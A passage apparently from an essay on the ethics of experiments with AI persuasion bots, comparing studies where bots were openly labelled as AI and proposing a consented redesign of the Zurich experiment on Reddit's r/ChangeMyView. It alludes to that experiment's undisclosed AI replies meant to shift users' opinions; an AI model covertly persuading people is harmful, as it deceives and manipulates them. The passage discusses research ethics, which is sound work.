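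Open disclosure is simpler, but some people then engage less. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an AI fact-checker that commented on YouTube videos from an account identified as an AI. Some comments started discussions, but one user just replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025), however, a bot suggested missing arguments in ten-minute group chats, and labeling it as an AI made no significant difference to how many different arguments people raised. The study didn't test whether anyone changed their mind.

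A better version of the Reddit experiment could recruit people who post regularly and agree that, over the next six months, some replies to their posts may come from an AI. Software would add an AI reply, visible only to the poster, to a random half of their posts. Participants would privately rate their opinion before posting, a day later and a month later. They would be somewhat warier than the people in the Zurich experiment, and volunteers might trust AI more than other users do. But the study would measure how much the AI changed opinions, and for how long, on topics the participants had chosen themselves.

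The forum's members would still need a say, because they would be replying to people taking part in an experiment. Straub's *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* reports that nearly 40 per cent of social media users value transparency above every other feature of such research, and proposes that users help shape the experiments from the start. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView have worked with researchers before and told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help those who ask first.
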